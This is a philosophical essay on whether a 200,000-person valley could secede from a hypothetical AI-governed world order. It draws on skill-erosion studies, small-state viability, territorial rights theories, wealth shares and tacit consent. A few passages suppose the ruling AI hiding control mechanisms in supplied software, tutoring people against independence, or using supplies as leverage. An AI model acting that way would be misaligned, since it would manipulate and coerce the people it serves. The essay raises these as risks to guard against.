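Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave some participants an AI assistant for a series of fraction or reading problems, then removed it without warning. In all three randomised experiments, they solved fewer of the remaining problems than people who had never had the assistant. The first experiment probably exaggerated the gap, because the researchers excluded weak participants from the control group more effectively than from the AI group. They fixed this in the second experiment, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. People who had asked the AI for answers did worst,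 while those who had asked for hints did about as well as the control group. The researchers tested participants immediately after removing the assistant, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with AI help. The AI group did worse on a quiz taken without AI. According to Anthropic, the gap was largest on debugging questions, which test whether people can tell that something is wrong and why. A newly independent government would need the same ability when its power grid or payroll failed.

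Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study a technical topic and write an essay. Students who could use AI did better on an unaided test right afterwards, and a smaller gain remained a week later. The gain faded for those who had the AI write for them. But *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that participants in several of these experiments chose how to use the AI, so the way they used it may not explain the difference in their results.

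Evidence on whether experienced workers lose skill after using AI comes mainly from colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues, in which 19 experienced doctors working without AI found fewer precancerous growths after their clinics introduced it than before. The study had no control group, and Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, said that a sharp rise in workload might explain the drop (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports no significant change in the unaided performance of 13 Norwegian doctors who were followed before, during and after AI use, but the sample was too small to rule out a slight loss.

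| Study | Tested | Unaided result after AI use | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, fractions, first experiment | 305 people | 57% solved | 74% without AI |
| Liu and colleagues, fractions, second experiment | 585 people | 71% solved | 77% without AI |
| Liu and colleagues, reading | 168 people | 76% solved | 89% without AI |
| Shen and Tamkin, programming quiz | 52 developers | 50% | 67% without AI |
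| Contractor and Reyes, same day | 211 students | about 64% | 56% without AI |
| Contractor and Reyes, a week later | 211 students | about 54% | 50% without AI |
| Budzyń and colleagues, growths found | 19 doctors | 22.4% of examinations | 28.4% before AI |
| Pedersen and colleagues, polyps found, experienced | 6 doctors | 27.2% of examinations | 28.3% before AI |
| Pedersen and colleagues, polyps found, inexperienced | 7 doctors | 36.3% of examinations | 31.9% before AI |

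Aviation has a longer record of how automation affects skills. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that automation leaves pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakens their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. Governing depends heavily on those three abilities. The order's subjects would also rely on AI for decades, probably for free. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people asked for more help when it cost less, and that those who asked for help did worse once it was gone.

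### Why going back is hard

*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) presents a mathematical model of when a population would return to working without AI. Each person has a skill between 0 and 1, which rises towards 1 while they work unaided and falls towards 0 while they rely on AI. The value of unaided work equals the person's skill, while work done with AI has a fixed value, *b*. People tend to copy others who are doing better.

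A population of experts adopts AI only if *b* is above 1. But once everyone has lost their skills, they return to unaided work only if *b* falls below a much lower threshold, 0.32 in the main example. The few who try to go back are bad at the work at first, and many give up before relearning it. Doubling the speed of relearning raises the threshold to 0.49, while the speed at which skills fade doesn't affect it.

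Under the order, AI would outperform human experts at almost everything, so *b* would stay above 1. In the model, people choosing individually would never go back. The valley would have to give up the AI by a joint decision and put up with bad service while people relearned their jobs. The model leaves out schools and parliaments, so it can illustrate the difficulty but not measure it.

Lambiotte also finds that two populations with the same average skill can end up in opposite states. In one example, skill contributes about three times as much to a return to working without AI when it belongs to people who still work unaided. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) similarly finds that dependence is easier to escape when people stick to their way of working, although the population may then split into skilled people and people who need AI. A valley that had kept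 some human midwives, judges and engineers in practice would therefore have a better chance than you would expect from its average skill.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Few people may want to keep practising skills that AI could replace. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that when people expect AI to take over a task, they invest less in learning it, which makes the takeover more likely. A teenager in the valley would be unlikely to spend ten years learning medicine if a machine would still be better at it.

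They argue mainly that states have served their citizens partly because they needed people to pay taxes, fight and staff government offices. Governments funded by oil need taxes less and tend to answer to their citizens less. If AI generated the revenue and did the work of soldiers and officials, elections might continue, but citizens would lose much of the influence that came from being needed. This could happen without a sudden takeover or a plan to exclude anyone.

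*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such accounts for assuming that technology will advance without interruption. This is a fair objection to a forecast, but it matters less under an AI-governed world order, where superintelligence already exists. A benevolent order might also care for people it didn't need.

The argument may therefore be more useful as a warning about the valley after independence. If the new human government bought machines to collect taxes and police the streets, it could manage without its people, just as the benevolent AI ruler could.

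### Is a population of 200,000 enough?

Wellman expects groups with fewer people and resources to have more difficulty sustaining a viable state, but existing states suggest that 200,000 people are enough. Samoa has roughly that many and has been independent since 1962, with its own parliament, courts, police, hospitals and national university. Iceland had about 204,000 people in 1970, when its infant death rate was already among the lowest in the world. Liechtenstein governs itself with about 40,000 people and Tuvalu with about 10,000.

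These states get a lot of help from other countries. Samoa has no army, and it sends some patients to New Zealand for treatment. Saint Lucia, with about 180,000 people, shares a supreme court and a currency with its neighbours. Liechtenstein uses the Swiss franc and sends some of its prisoners to Austria.

At staffing levels common in Europe today, the valley would need roughly 700 doctors, 1,600 nurses, 700 police officers, 40 judges and 2,000 teachers. That is about 5,000 people, or 2.5% of its population. Specialists would be a bigger problem. Perhaps 25 babies a year would be born with heart defects, and too few of them would need surgery to keep a children's heart surgeon in practice. Iceland can send such children abroad, but the valley could send them only to the AI-governed order.

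### What earlier exit projects had to rebuild

Some of the valley's people might hope to do without much government. *No Mods, No Masters*, a draft study by Sobel and Grimmelmann (2025), examines "cyberlibertarian" projects that tried to escape the state through technology, including micronations, floating settlements, cryptocurrencies and online communities. John Perry Barlow, for example, predicted in his 1996 *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* that order would emerge online without an elected government.

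The projects came under pressure to adopt the bureaucracy they had tried to escape, because somebody had to settle their members' disputes. Sobel and Grimmelmann conclude that people cannot avoid governance. They think bureaucracy is only one form of it, but one that keeps reappearing, much as unrelated animals have evolved the shape of a crab. This is indirect evidence about the valley, since people can leave an online community much more easily than a town. But neighbours who share a river and a road would probably need courts and clerks more than members of an online community do.

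People ran bureaucracies for thousands of years before computers, which helps the valley's case. But leavers who hadn't planned for a civil service would need one quickly, and they might use AI because it would be the fastest way to staff one.

### Could the valley keep some AI?

The valley's people object to who has final authority, so they could keep some AI without contradicting themselves. A sensible rule would be to keep only tools that people can check, switch off and manage without for a while. A flood-forecasting program would pass, because anyone can compare its forecasts with the river. A program that decided custody disputes would fail, even if its decisions were good, because the valley's judges would gradually lose the ability to decide such cases.

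In their skill experiment, Shen and Tamkin identified six ways developers used AI. Developers who used it in the three ways that kept them thinking, such as asking for explanations, averaged 65% to 86% on a quiz, while those who used it in the other three ways averaged 24% to 39%. The valley might therefore also ban AI that does a job but allow AI that explains it, at least in schools, hospitals and courts. Hospitals could work without AI for one week a month so that doctors keep their skills.

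People in the valley might be unable to tell whether a program supplied by the world order contained a hidden means of control. An old model from the 2020s would be safer in this respect, because people would have had decades to study it. Such a model would do little to protect the valley from an attacker with better AI, but defense is a separate problem from self-government.

### Medicine and power from the order

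A state can normally depend on others for essentials without losing its independence. Iceland imports nearly all its medicines and is still sovereign, but it can look for another supplier if one makes unreasonable demands. The valley's only supplier would be the order, which could win any dispute by threatening to stop the insulin.

Requiring complete self-sufficiency would be too strict, because no small state has it. A fairer test is what would happen if the order stopped its supplies. If the valley fell back to the medicine of 2020, some people would die who might have lived, but the government would still be doing what legitimate governments did then. If the valley lost power and its hospitals closed within a week, it would not be viable, and the order could end its independence at any time by cutting off supplies.

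Electricity would be easier to supply than medicine, since the valley has a river and engineers have built hydroelectric stations since the 1880s. For medicine, the valley would need large stocks and a few factories for the most important drugs. It would be much safer if the state it used to belong to also left the AI-governed order. Denmark, with about 6 million people, is one of the world's main producers of insulin, so a country of 5 million could plausibly become a second supplier.

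### Does the order owe the valley training?

If the order had made people dependent by keeping them ignorant, it would clearly owe them help in recovering. It may owe them help even if it had done nothing wrong, much as Antonio owed Bathsheba a lift out of town. A superintelligence could easily teach 5,000 people to run a small state, and the valley's first years might be deadly without that training.

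The Belgian Congo shows what can happen when a country becomes independent without being prepared for self-government. At independence in 1960, fewer than thirty Congolese had university degrees, and the army mutinied within a week. The United Nations Charter already required powers governing trust territories to prepare them for self-government or independence, but this duty did not cover the Congo.

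AI might be good at teaching people the skills they need to govern themselves without it. Contractor and Reyes found that students who used AI as a tutor kept their gains a week later, when they had to work without it. But the order's AI tutors could turn their pupils against independence, so human teachers should take over as soon as there are enough of them.

The greater risk is that the training would never end. Colonial powers often said their subjects were not ready, and in 1960 the UN General Assembly declared that inadequate preparation should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence. The order could make the same excuse for centuries, especially if it set the exams. A fixed end date would protect the valley better. The order might teach for twelve years, about as long as it takes to train a specialist doctor, after which the valley would decide for itself whether it was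 ready.

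## What land and resources could those who leave take?

Even if the valley had enough trained judges and midwives, it would need land, and the order already governs all of it. The legal scholar Lea Brilmayer stresses that secessionists take land from an existing state as well as ending their allegiance to it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A people can be very distinct and still have no claim to the particular land it wants. *Secession and the Two Types of Territorial Claims* (Brilmayer 2015) describes the conventional view, which is that would-be secessionists deserve a state if they are a sufficiently distinct people.

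Margaret Moore's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Territorial Rights and Territorial Justice*, defines territory as the area over which a political authority has jurisdiction, meaning the right to make and enforce law. Territory is therefore different from property. If the valley seceded, its farmers would own the same fields as before, but the valley's government would decide the rules of ownership. Control of natural resources and borders often goes with jurisdiction but needs its own justification. Canada's provinces, for example, have wide powers over natural resources but no border controls between them. The valley might therefore have a good claim to govern its land but a weaker claim to all the resources under it.

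In *Territory and Self-Determination*, Stilz distinguishes a people's claim to be in a place from a state's right to govern it. An AI might govern a valley well, but it has no home there to lose, so any claim it has to the valley must come from the people it governs.

### The right to stay where your life is

An occupancy right is a person's right to live in the place where their life is based and not be removed from it. In an interview with Morales-Gálvez (2021), *Territoriality, Sovereignty and Secession*, Stilz adds a right to return and a right to use the area for social, cultural and economic purposes. Her reason is that people's plans often depend on a particular place. A hill farmer can't lead the same life in a distant city, even in a better house. To hold the right, people must not occupy the place unjustly, but they don't need an unbroken chain of rightful owners behind them. The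 right is weaker than ownership, as it gives people less power to keep others out.

Occupancy does more to settle which land a group would take than to show that the group may govern itself there. The order could refuse the valley independence without moving any residents, so occupancy doesn't by itself entitle anyone to secede.

Stilz also thinks the right to govern requires basic justice and a political will that a significant majority of the occupants share. She usually prefers self-government within the state, but she thinks there is often a moral right to secede, even without injustice, if nearly everyone in the territory supports it, war is unlikely and both states would be viable. The valley doesn't meet the first of these conditions because 30% of its people are opposed. A smaller territory without the two southern towns might qualify, since support there is 93%. The former state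 has an easier case because Stilz thinks a historical injustice makes a right to secede more likely.

She rejects the single objector's claim. She argues that a government can't provide courts, zoning and environmental rules house by house, because they need a continuous area, and that people have a duty of justice to cooperate in governments that can provide them.

Moore distinguishes an individual's right to reside somewhere from a group's right to occupy a place where its members pursue shared projects. She bases territorial claims only on the group's right, and accepts that this right identifies a group's heartland but not its exact boundary. The valley's people could easily claim the villages along the river, but the high pastures would be harder to claim if neighbouring herders used them too.

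### Does everyone have a claim to the valley?

Citizens who are free to live anywhere in a state can argue that they have occupancy rights to all of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this as an objection to choice theory. If the order allowed free movement, all 8 billion of its subjects could object to losing the valley. The encyclopedia replies that residents have stronger rights, at least if their individual and shared projects depend on living there. Someone in Lagos would lose the option of moving to the valley, but the valley's residents would be deciding how to govern their home.

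The valley could reduce the loss by letting outsiders visit and settle, and Stilz's view that the right to exclude is limited suggests that the valley should let some of them in. But if more than 80,000 supporters of the order moved there, they and the existing opponents of independence could outvote everyone else and return the valley to the order.

Catala presses a similar objection in *Secession and Annexation*. Choice theorists such as Harry Beran say that territory belongs to the people, not the state. This could mean that each region belongs to its residents, or that the whole territory belongs to the whole population. Beran assumes the first. But if everyone in Vermont moved to Death Valley, as American citizens may do, it seems implausible that they could then take it out of the United States. Wellman argues that a group can take land if it can govern it without the state's help,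 but being able to govern land doesn't make it the group's, just as being able to drive a car as well as its owner doesn't make the car yours.

Catala thinks a group can have a valid claim even if the whole territory belongs to everyone. A region can keep land its people occupied before they joined the state, just as a divorcing spouse usually keeps what they owned before the marriage. Since the date of joining may be arbitrary, Catala relies mainly on whether a group has cooperated socially and politically on the land for at least three or four generations. The group must also judge that the state doesn't represent its interests well enough.

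The valley could probably meet this test, because today's eighteen-year-olds swim the river as their grandparents did, but the 40 million scattered opponents of AI could not. If they all moved to one sparsely populated region and voted to leave, they would be in the same position as the Vermonters, unless the order gave them the land.

### Who knows the river?

In *Land, Conflict, and Justice*, Kolers bases territorial rights on a group's bond with its land. The group must be an "ethnogeographic community", whose members share a view of what land is and why it matters, and whose patterns of land use closely interact. It gains this right by achieving "plenitude", which means that the place is internally diverse and distinct from other places, and that the community plans to keep it so indefinitely. Plenitude doesn't require buildings, so people who protect a forest can achieve it too.

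A place that looks empty to outsiders may hold a great deal for local people. Kolers would begin to settle disputes by "asking what is there, and seeing who knows", rather than by asking who holds a place sacred. A superintelligence might know every current in the valley's river and have much better plans for the water. But Kolers gives territory to communities that live in some particular way with the land, and the order might manage this river just as it manages ten thousand others, while the valley's people have a use for it that nobody else has.

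This reply doesn't fully remove the difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that different claimants may satisfy different parts of plenitude, and Kolers doesn't explain which part should count most. For example, the order's other subjects might use the same river for irrigation and have a better plan for preserving it.

Even a valid territorial right doesn't always support a state. For statehood, Kolers requires that nobody has a competing right and that the territory is resilient, meaning that its society could recover if one of its natural or social systems failed. If the valley's food, power and transport all depend on one river, a bad flood could ruin it. The valley might then deserve control over its land but not sovereignty. A country of 5 million people, with several regions and rivers, would be more likely to qualify for statehood. The single objector isn't a community,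 so their garden qualifies for neither territorial control nor statehood.

### Land that follows its owners

John Locke thought people could own land before governments existed. In his account, they then formed a state by consent and brought their land with them, so the state's territory consisted of its members' property. A. John Simmons defends a modern version of this view in *Boundaries of Authority* (2016). A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews presents his theory as a rival to Kantian, nationalist and plebiscitary theories of territory.

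On this view, if the order took power without people's consent, it never gained authority over their land. The valley's 140,000 supporters of independence could withdraw their own land without winning a vote, and the single objector could withdraw a garden. The opponents' land would stay in the order, leaving holes in the seceding territory. Hillel Steiner, another philosopher in Locke's tradition, accepts such "Swiss cheese" borders.

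Simmons argues that people who join a political society normally consent to whatever arrangements it needs to be peaceful and stable, which can include limits on withdrawing land that also bind later owners. But this argument covers only land whose owners joined. Somebody who voted for the handover to AI might have committed their house to the order permanently. A granddaughter who inherited it would then have to keep it there, while a neighbour whose family had refused to consent could withdraw theirs.

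Simmons's view is especially favourable to the former state, because he denies that historic rights to land weaken with time. He thinks settler states wronged indigenous peoples twice, by ruling them without consent and by taking land they owned collectively. By the same reasoning, the former state's people could pass their claim on to their descendants, and the order could not defeat it by waiting. Critics reply that rights protect interests, which can change over generations. Simmons also says little about how to remedy past wrongs.

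*Property and Legitimacy* makes the more basic objection that if a government's authority needs consent, so does ownership, because both put other people under duties. Since nobody ever consented to ownership, nobody would then own any natural resources, and the valley's farmers would have no better title to their fields than the order has.

### How much is an equal share?

None of these theories specifies how much land a group may take. A large tribe of hunters might meet Kolers's criteria for half a continent. Locke required people who claimed land to leave "enough, and as good" for others, and Simmons limits holdings to a fair share, but neither limit is easy to convert into square kilometres. Weltman asks whether secessionists can "grab as much as they want". Steiner gives the clearest answer, which is that everyone has an equal claim to the world's natural resources, so people who hold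 more than their share owe compensation to those who hold less.

Earth has about 149 million square kilometres of land. If it were divided equally per person, the valley, with 0.0025% of the population, would get about 3,725 square kilometres, roughly the size of Majorca. The former state would get an area about the size of Hungary, and the single objector would get 1.9 hectares, or two to three football pitches.

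Under Steiner's theory, people are entitled to equal shares of land and resources by value, not by area. This matters because about 14 million square kilometres of the total are in Antarctica. If the valley's land were worth half the world average per square kilometre, its people could hold 7,450 square kilometres without owing anything. If the same area were worth the average, they would owe the rest of the world the value of half of it each year.

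Mathias Risse, who builds on the seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius, also thinks humanity owns the Earth in common, but draws a different conclusion. He would let people keep migrants out only if they were using their resources at least as intensively as people do on average. On his view, people living in a valley with twice their share of resources would have to admit newcomers.

Kolers objects that equal shares impose one culture's idea of land on everybody. Steiner's method treats places as interchangeable if they have the same value, as a property developer might. The order could give the valley's people their equal share as 3,725 square kilometres of excellent farmland in another country, but they would lose their river. It seems more reasonable to use equal shares to decide what a group owes for the land it keeps, and the group's attachment to a place to decide where that land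 is.

| Account | The valley | The former state | The single objector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupancy (Stilz and Moore) | A claim to its heartland; independence more likely with near-unanimous support | A strong claim, because it also suffered an injustice | A right to remain at home, but not to leave the order with it |
| Bond with the land (Kolers) | A territorial right, but perhaps not a state | Statehood, if it is resilient and has no rival claimant | None |
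| Individual property (Simmons) | The holdings of those who never consented | Those holdings, and a claim that doesn't expire | The garden, if the owner never consented |
| Equal shares (Steiner) | Resources worth 3,725 km² of average land | Resources worth about 93,000 km² | Resources worth 1.9 hectares |

### Who made the wealth?

Land may be a small part of what leavers could claim. Suppose that the world produced goods and services worth $100 trillion a year before AI rule and produces $1,000 trillion a year under it. Equal shares would be as follows:

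| Claimant | Share of output before AI rule | Share of output under AI rule |
|---|---|---|
| The valley (200,000 people) | $2.5 billion a year | $25 billion a year |
| The former state (5 million people) | $62.5 billion a year | $625 billion a year |
| The single objector | $12,500 a year | $125,000 a year |

Neither occupancy nor Kolers's theory would give the valley any of this income, because both concern places. A Lockean theory of compensation would suggest the smaller figures. On that theory, if the order wrongly took over a country, it should restore what the country's people would otherwise have had, which might have been an ordinary human economy. But they might instead have used AI without letting it rule them, and compensation would then have to include some of the gains from AI.

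Steiner would use present-day values, but only for natural resources. If these account for a tenth of output, the valley's share is $2.5 billion a year, which happens to equal its share of the whole economy before AI rule. He wouldn't divide all output equally, because he thinks people should keep what they make from their resources. But under the order, people make very little. If labour gave people a claim to the AI's output, almost nobody would have one, and the valley's people would have no weaker a claim than anyone else.

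The companies that built the first systems might say that their investors own the output. But Steiner also denies that the dead can bequeath property, and holds that everyone shares what they leave. By that rule, once the builders and investors had died, the AI would belong to everyone equally, and the valley's share would rise towards $25 billion. People who accept inheritance can make a weaker case for sharing the AI, since the early models learned from the writing of millions of people who weren't paid.

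The valley's people can reject the order and ask for its money without being hypocritical, because their complaint is about who rules, not about whether machines should make things. An employee who resigns because she objects to her boss keeps the pension she has earned. The comparison is imperfect, because the valley's people may not have earned anything, but neither have the people who stay.

A better objection to paying the valley a share every year for ever is that output in the order's second century will depend on decisions and risks that the valley took no part in. If the valley can claim a share of every later gain, it should presumably bear a share of every later loss too, which would make it more like a shareholder than an independent country. This is a reason for making a single payment at the time of leaving.

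### Divorce from a richer partner

People often worry that choice theory would let rich regions abandon poor ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wellman replies by comparing secession to divorce. A rich spouse may divorce a poor one but may have to keep supporting them, often beyond bare subsistence. A rich region may likewise secede and still owe money to the people it leaves. The encyclopedia objects that a court can make a former spouse pay, but no international body could make a new state pay.

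The valley would be the poorer party in the split. After independence it might produce a few billion dollars a year, while the rest of the world produced almost $1,000 trillion. This reverses the usual worry about secession. If leavers took nothing, everyone else could divide up the $25 billion a year that would have gone to the valley, and would have a small financial reason to encourage unpopular or expensive communities to leave.

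The problem of enforcement is also reversed. The order could easily collect a debt from the valley, but nobody could make the order pay maintenance, and it could threaten to stop paying whenever it disliked one of the valley's laws. A single payment would again be safer.

Catala's marriage analogy could be used to estimate a departing group's share of wealth, although Catala applies it only to land. Under community property rules, each spouse keeps what they brought to the marriage and they divide what they acquired during it. Wealth accumulated under the order would be joint property, but income after the separation would not. Suppose that wealth equaled five years' output, or $5,000 trillion. The valley's equal share would be $125 billion. Invested at 4%, it would yield $5 billion a year, a fifth of what the valley would receive by staying but twice its share of output before AI rule. The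 valley would have to hold much of this share in land, equipment and medicines, because financial investments in the order's economy would leave it dependent on the order.

Catala has also argued that secession theorists neglect what leavers may owe the people they leave behind. In Catala's view, members of a state owe one another a fair distribution because living together can leave some of them at the mercy of others, and secession doesn't end that obligation. Catala was thinking mainly of rich regions, but if the aim is to prevent domination, the order would owe the valley more than the valley owed it. An order that made people dependent and then let them leave only with nothing would be using poverty to keep them from leaving.

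The cost would be small at first. If a thousand valleys with a total of 200 million people left, equal shares for all of them would come to 2.5% of the world's wealth. The world order would find it harder to object to that expense than to the precedent their leaving would set.

### Could they leave for space?

Settlers on Mars would displace nobody, and they would take territory from the order only if it had already claimed the planet. Article II of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids states from appropriating the Moon, the planets or any other part of space by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. If the order inherited this obligation, it could not legally make Mars its territory.

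If the Outer Space Treaty applied to the settlers, they could not found a territorial state on Mars. Under Article VIII, the state that registers a spacecraft keeps jurisdiction over the craft and the people on board, so the world order could claim authority over the settlers without owning land there. But states made the treaty to restrain one another, and a ruler without rivals might repeal it.

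Without Article II, a rule that land belongs to whoever first works it would favour the order, because its machines could reach and mine most of the solar system before the first human settlers were trained. Equal shares would protect latecomers better. Mars has a surface area of about 145 million square kilometres, nearly as much as Earth's land, so the valley's share would be about another 3,600 square kilometres, though that land would be almost worthless to people who couldn't reach it.

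Land on Mars would not satisfy the valley's claim, because its people want to govern the place where they already live, not emigrate. It would suit the 40 million scattered opponents of AI better, since they have no shared homeland to lose. But on Mars they would need machines to make their air and water, probably ones the order had designed. If the order stopped its supplies, a town on Mars might run out of air, while the valley could fall back on the medicine of 2020.

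## Does staying count as consent when there is nowhere else to go?

The order could answer all these claims to land and money by arguing that people have already agreed to its rule, since they live in its territory, use its roads and hospitals, and have never left. Philosophers call this tacit consent, which people give by keeping silent or carrying on as before.

### From Athens to Locke

The argument that staying counts as consent is about 2,400 years old. In Plato's *Crito*, Socrates is in prison awaiting execution, and a friend urges him to escape. Socrates imagines the Laws of Athens replying that any Athenian who has come of age and seen how the city works may take his goods and go where he pleases, so anyone who stays has agreed to obey. Leaving was a real option, because Athens had colonies and was one of about a thousand Greek city-states.

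Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that consent does not require a formal choice. Anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there for a week, or even travels on its highways tacitly consents to its government. But tacit consent binds people only while they do these things. A man who gives up his land may join another commonwealth or found a new one in empty places (*in vacuis locis*). Express consent normally binds for life. If a woman swore allegiance to an AI-governed world order, Locke would hold her to it, but she could not swear on behalf of her son.

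The son's freedom to leave the government he was born under would be of little use in an AI-governed world order, because he would have no other commonwealth to join and no empty place to settle. Locke took the many small states of history as evidence that people have this freedom. Without it, he argued, there would only ever have been "one universal monarchy", which the AI-governed order would closely resemble.

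### Hume's ship

In *Of the Original Contract*, Hume argued that a poor peasant has no free choice to leave his country if he knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages. He compared the peasant to a man who was carried onto a ship asleep and would drown if he jumped off, and whose staying aboard therefore doesn't show that he consents to the captain's rule. Hume thought staying could imply consent only if people believed they had a choice in the matter. His best example of tacit consent was a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its laws.

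Hume argued that a poor peasant doesn't consent to his government by staying, because he speaks no foreign language and can't afford to leave. A generous state could solve most of this problem by giving him language lessons, a ticket and some money. A single world government could afford to do the same for all 8 billion of its subjects, but it would have nowhere to send them. Even the richest person alive couldn't leave, and nobody could show consent by choosing to move there from another country.

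An AI-governed world order would remove even the modest consent that people can now give by choosing between states. Simmons has pointed out that everyone must already live in some state or other, and that all states make much the same core demands. But a Dane who moves to Canada has agreed to Canadian rule, even if she never agreed to live under a state at all.

### The right to leave a country

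Article 13 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own, and to return to their own. Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires member states to respect the right to leave, but allows them to restrict it by law where necessary for purposes such as national security or public health. The political philosopher Sharp defines the corresponding moral right as a claim-right to physically leave the territory of one's state, and distinguishes it from a right to renounce citizenship.

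Neither article gives anyone a general right to enter a foreign country, so the right to leave already depends on finding a state that will take you. Under the AI-governed order, the right to leave would have no use, because people could travel anywhere and still be within the order's jurisdiction. They would have only freedom of movement within a territory, which both articles list separately.

Losing the option to leave would matter even to people who never meant to go. Erez (2025), in *Citizenship Renunciation without Emigration*, describes the right to emigrate as a check on governments and as one basis of their legitimacy. East Germany built the Berlin Wall because millions of its citizens had left for the West. If the order divided the world into sectors, as in Tegmark's scenario, residents might leave a badly run sector and force it to improve, but nobody could leave the order itself.

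### When does silence count?

Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, lists five conditions that make silence count as consent. In his example, a chairman announces that the next board meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday and asks for objections. If nobody speaks, the members have agreed to come on Tuesday. The last two conditions exclude cases such as a chairman who asks objectors to cut off an arm, or a board that accepts objections only from members who can do a back handspring.

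| Simmons's condition | If the order never asks | If the order asks everyone at eighteen |
|---|---|---|
| People know that their consent is in question | Fails | Met |
| They have a reasonable time to object and know how to do it | Fails | Met |
| They know when that time ends | Fails | Met |
| Objecting is reasonable and fairly easy | Fails | Met if they can just say no; fails if they must leave |
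| Objecting doesn't have extremely bad consequences | Fails if they must leave | Depends on what happens to those who object |

The order could meet the first three conditions better than any human government. It could explain the choice privately to every eighteen-year-old, answer questions for a year, and send a reminder before the deadline.

The last two conditions are much harder to meet. If people can object only by leaving and have nowhere to go, they can't object at all. Simmons suspected that even a state that helped its poor to emigrate would fail the fifth condition, because people can't take their home, family and friends with them.

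Suppose instead that an eighteen-year-old can say no and nothing bad happens to her. This seems to satisfy Simmons's conditions, but if the order goes on governing her exactly as before, her answer has made no difference. In Simmons's example, the board members' silence gave Jones a right he didn't normally have, to move the meeting. If he had been entitled to move it whatever they said, they would have had nothing to consent to. The example therefore depends on a condition Simmons doesn't list separately, that a refusal must leave the ruler without some right that consent would have given.

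Erez proposes letting citizens refuse consent by renouncing their citizenship while they go on living where they are, much as foreign residents do. They would give up their political rights as a public act of dissent, but might still have to obey the law and pay taxes. Most liberal democracies let people renounce only if they have or can get another nationality, so that nobody becomes stateless. A world order would have to drop this rule to allow renunciation, because there would be no other nationality to get.

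This would be a gentle way to refuse, but the objectors would remain under the AI's authority. Klosko (1991), in *Reformist Consent and Political Obligation*, finds a dilemma in Michael Walzer's earlier version of the idea. Either the objectors enjoy the main benefits of government without any obligations, or they have obligations they never consented to.

On Simmons's view, the order's popularity wouldn't show consent either, because approving of a government is different from consenting to it. You can admire a surgeon without having authorised her to operate on you. He also denies that voting is normally a sign of consent, since most voters don't intend to consent to anything by it. The valley's people could therefore vote in council elections every four years without agreeing to be ruled by an AI.

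### The man in the locked room

In *Consent by Residence*, Puryear (2019) defends tacit consent against these objections. He borrows another example from Locke, in which a man wakes up in a locked room with someone he longs to talk to. The man is glad to stay, so he stays voluntarily, even though he couldn't leave. Puryear argues that most residents of liberal democracies are like this man. He accepts that people who would rather live elsewhere don't consent by staying, but guesses that they make up less than a tenth of the American population. He also makes an exception for people whose wish to stay results from brainwashing or similar manipulation.

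Puryear thinks people can consent without realising it, as long as they ought to realise it. He thinks they could work it out from travel, because they know that entering a foreign country puts them under its laws. This would be harder for people who had never crossed a national border, although the world order could tell them.

If Puryear is right, contented people can consent even without an exit, and most of the order's 8 billion subjects might have done so. But his test gives a strange result for the valley's 140,000 supporters of independence, who want to stay by their river and be rid of the order. Puryear counts people as staying willingly even if they stay out of attachment to a place, and he says they need not willingly accept the state's authority. Taken literally, his test would count the secessionists' staying out of love for their valley as consent to the government they want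 to leave.

People who stay in the valley seem to consent only to living there. Similarly, a man who stays in a locked room for the conversation hasn't agreed to obey whoever locked the door.

### A territory for dissenters

Harry Beran, whose choice theory of secession is also based on consent, thinks consent can bind even when the alternative is terrible. A patient who must enter hospital or die is still bound by her promise to follow the hospital's rules. Klosko accepts this, but only because the hospital didn't cause her illness. If the hospital's agent had infected her to extract the promise, the promise wouldn't bind her. In *Political Obligation* (1992), Horton similarly contrasts a man who hands his money to a robber with one who agrees to a life-saving operation. Both would die if they refused, but only the second consents.

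On this view, it matters why there is nowhere else to go. If every other government had collapsed before the order took over, the order would be more like the honest hospital. If it absorbed working countries and then treated their people's presence as consent, it would be more like the hospital that spread the infection. The former state's 5 million people would have the best grounds for saying that their consent was worthless.

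Beran proposes setting aside a "dissenters' territory" for people who refuse to join the state, so that they have an alternative to consenting. Klosko objects that Beran says little about what life there would be like, and that moving there would have all the disadvantages of emigration as well as a stigma. Under an AI-governed world order, this territory might be the only alternative on Earth, so conditions there would determine whether anyone else's staying meant much as consent.

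The order's laws would have to stop at the boundary, or the territory would just be another sector. If all 40 million scattered opponents of AI moved there, the territory would need about 745,000 square kilometres, slightly less than the area of Chile, to give each of them an equal share of the Earth's land. The order should pay for the journey and let people change their minds for some years afterwards, because an irreversible decision at eighteen could easily be disastrous.

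It is harder to say how rich the territory should be. Klosko measures coercion from a baseline, which is how people would live if the ruler had never dealt with them. A ruler may threaten to withhold benefits it created, but not things people would have had anyway. Klosko sets the baseline at life without any state benefits. But the order replaced countries that already had hospitals and power stations, so a fairer baseline would be the economy before AI rule, which produced $12,500 a year per person. Dissenters would then have a claim to roughly that standard of living, but not to everything the order can provide. Klosko adds that withholding benefits from people who refuse to consent may do their children a serious injustice, so the order should keep treating the territory's sick children.

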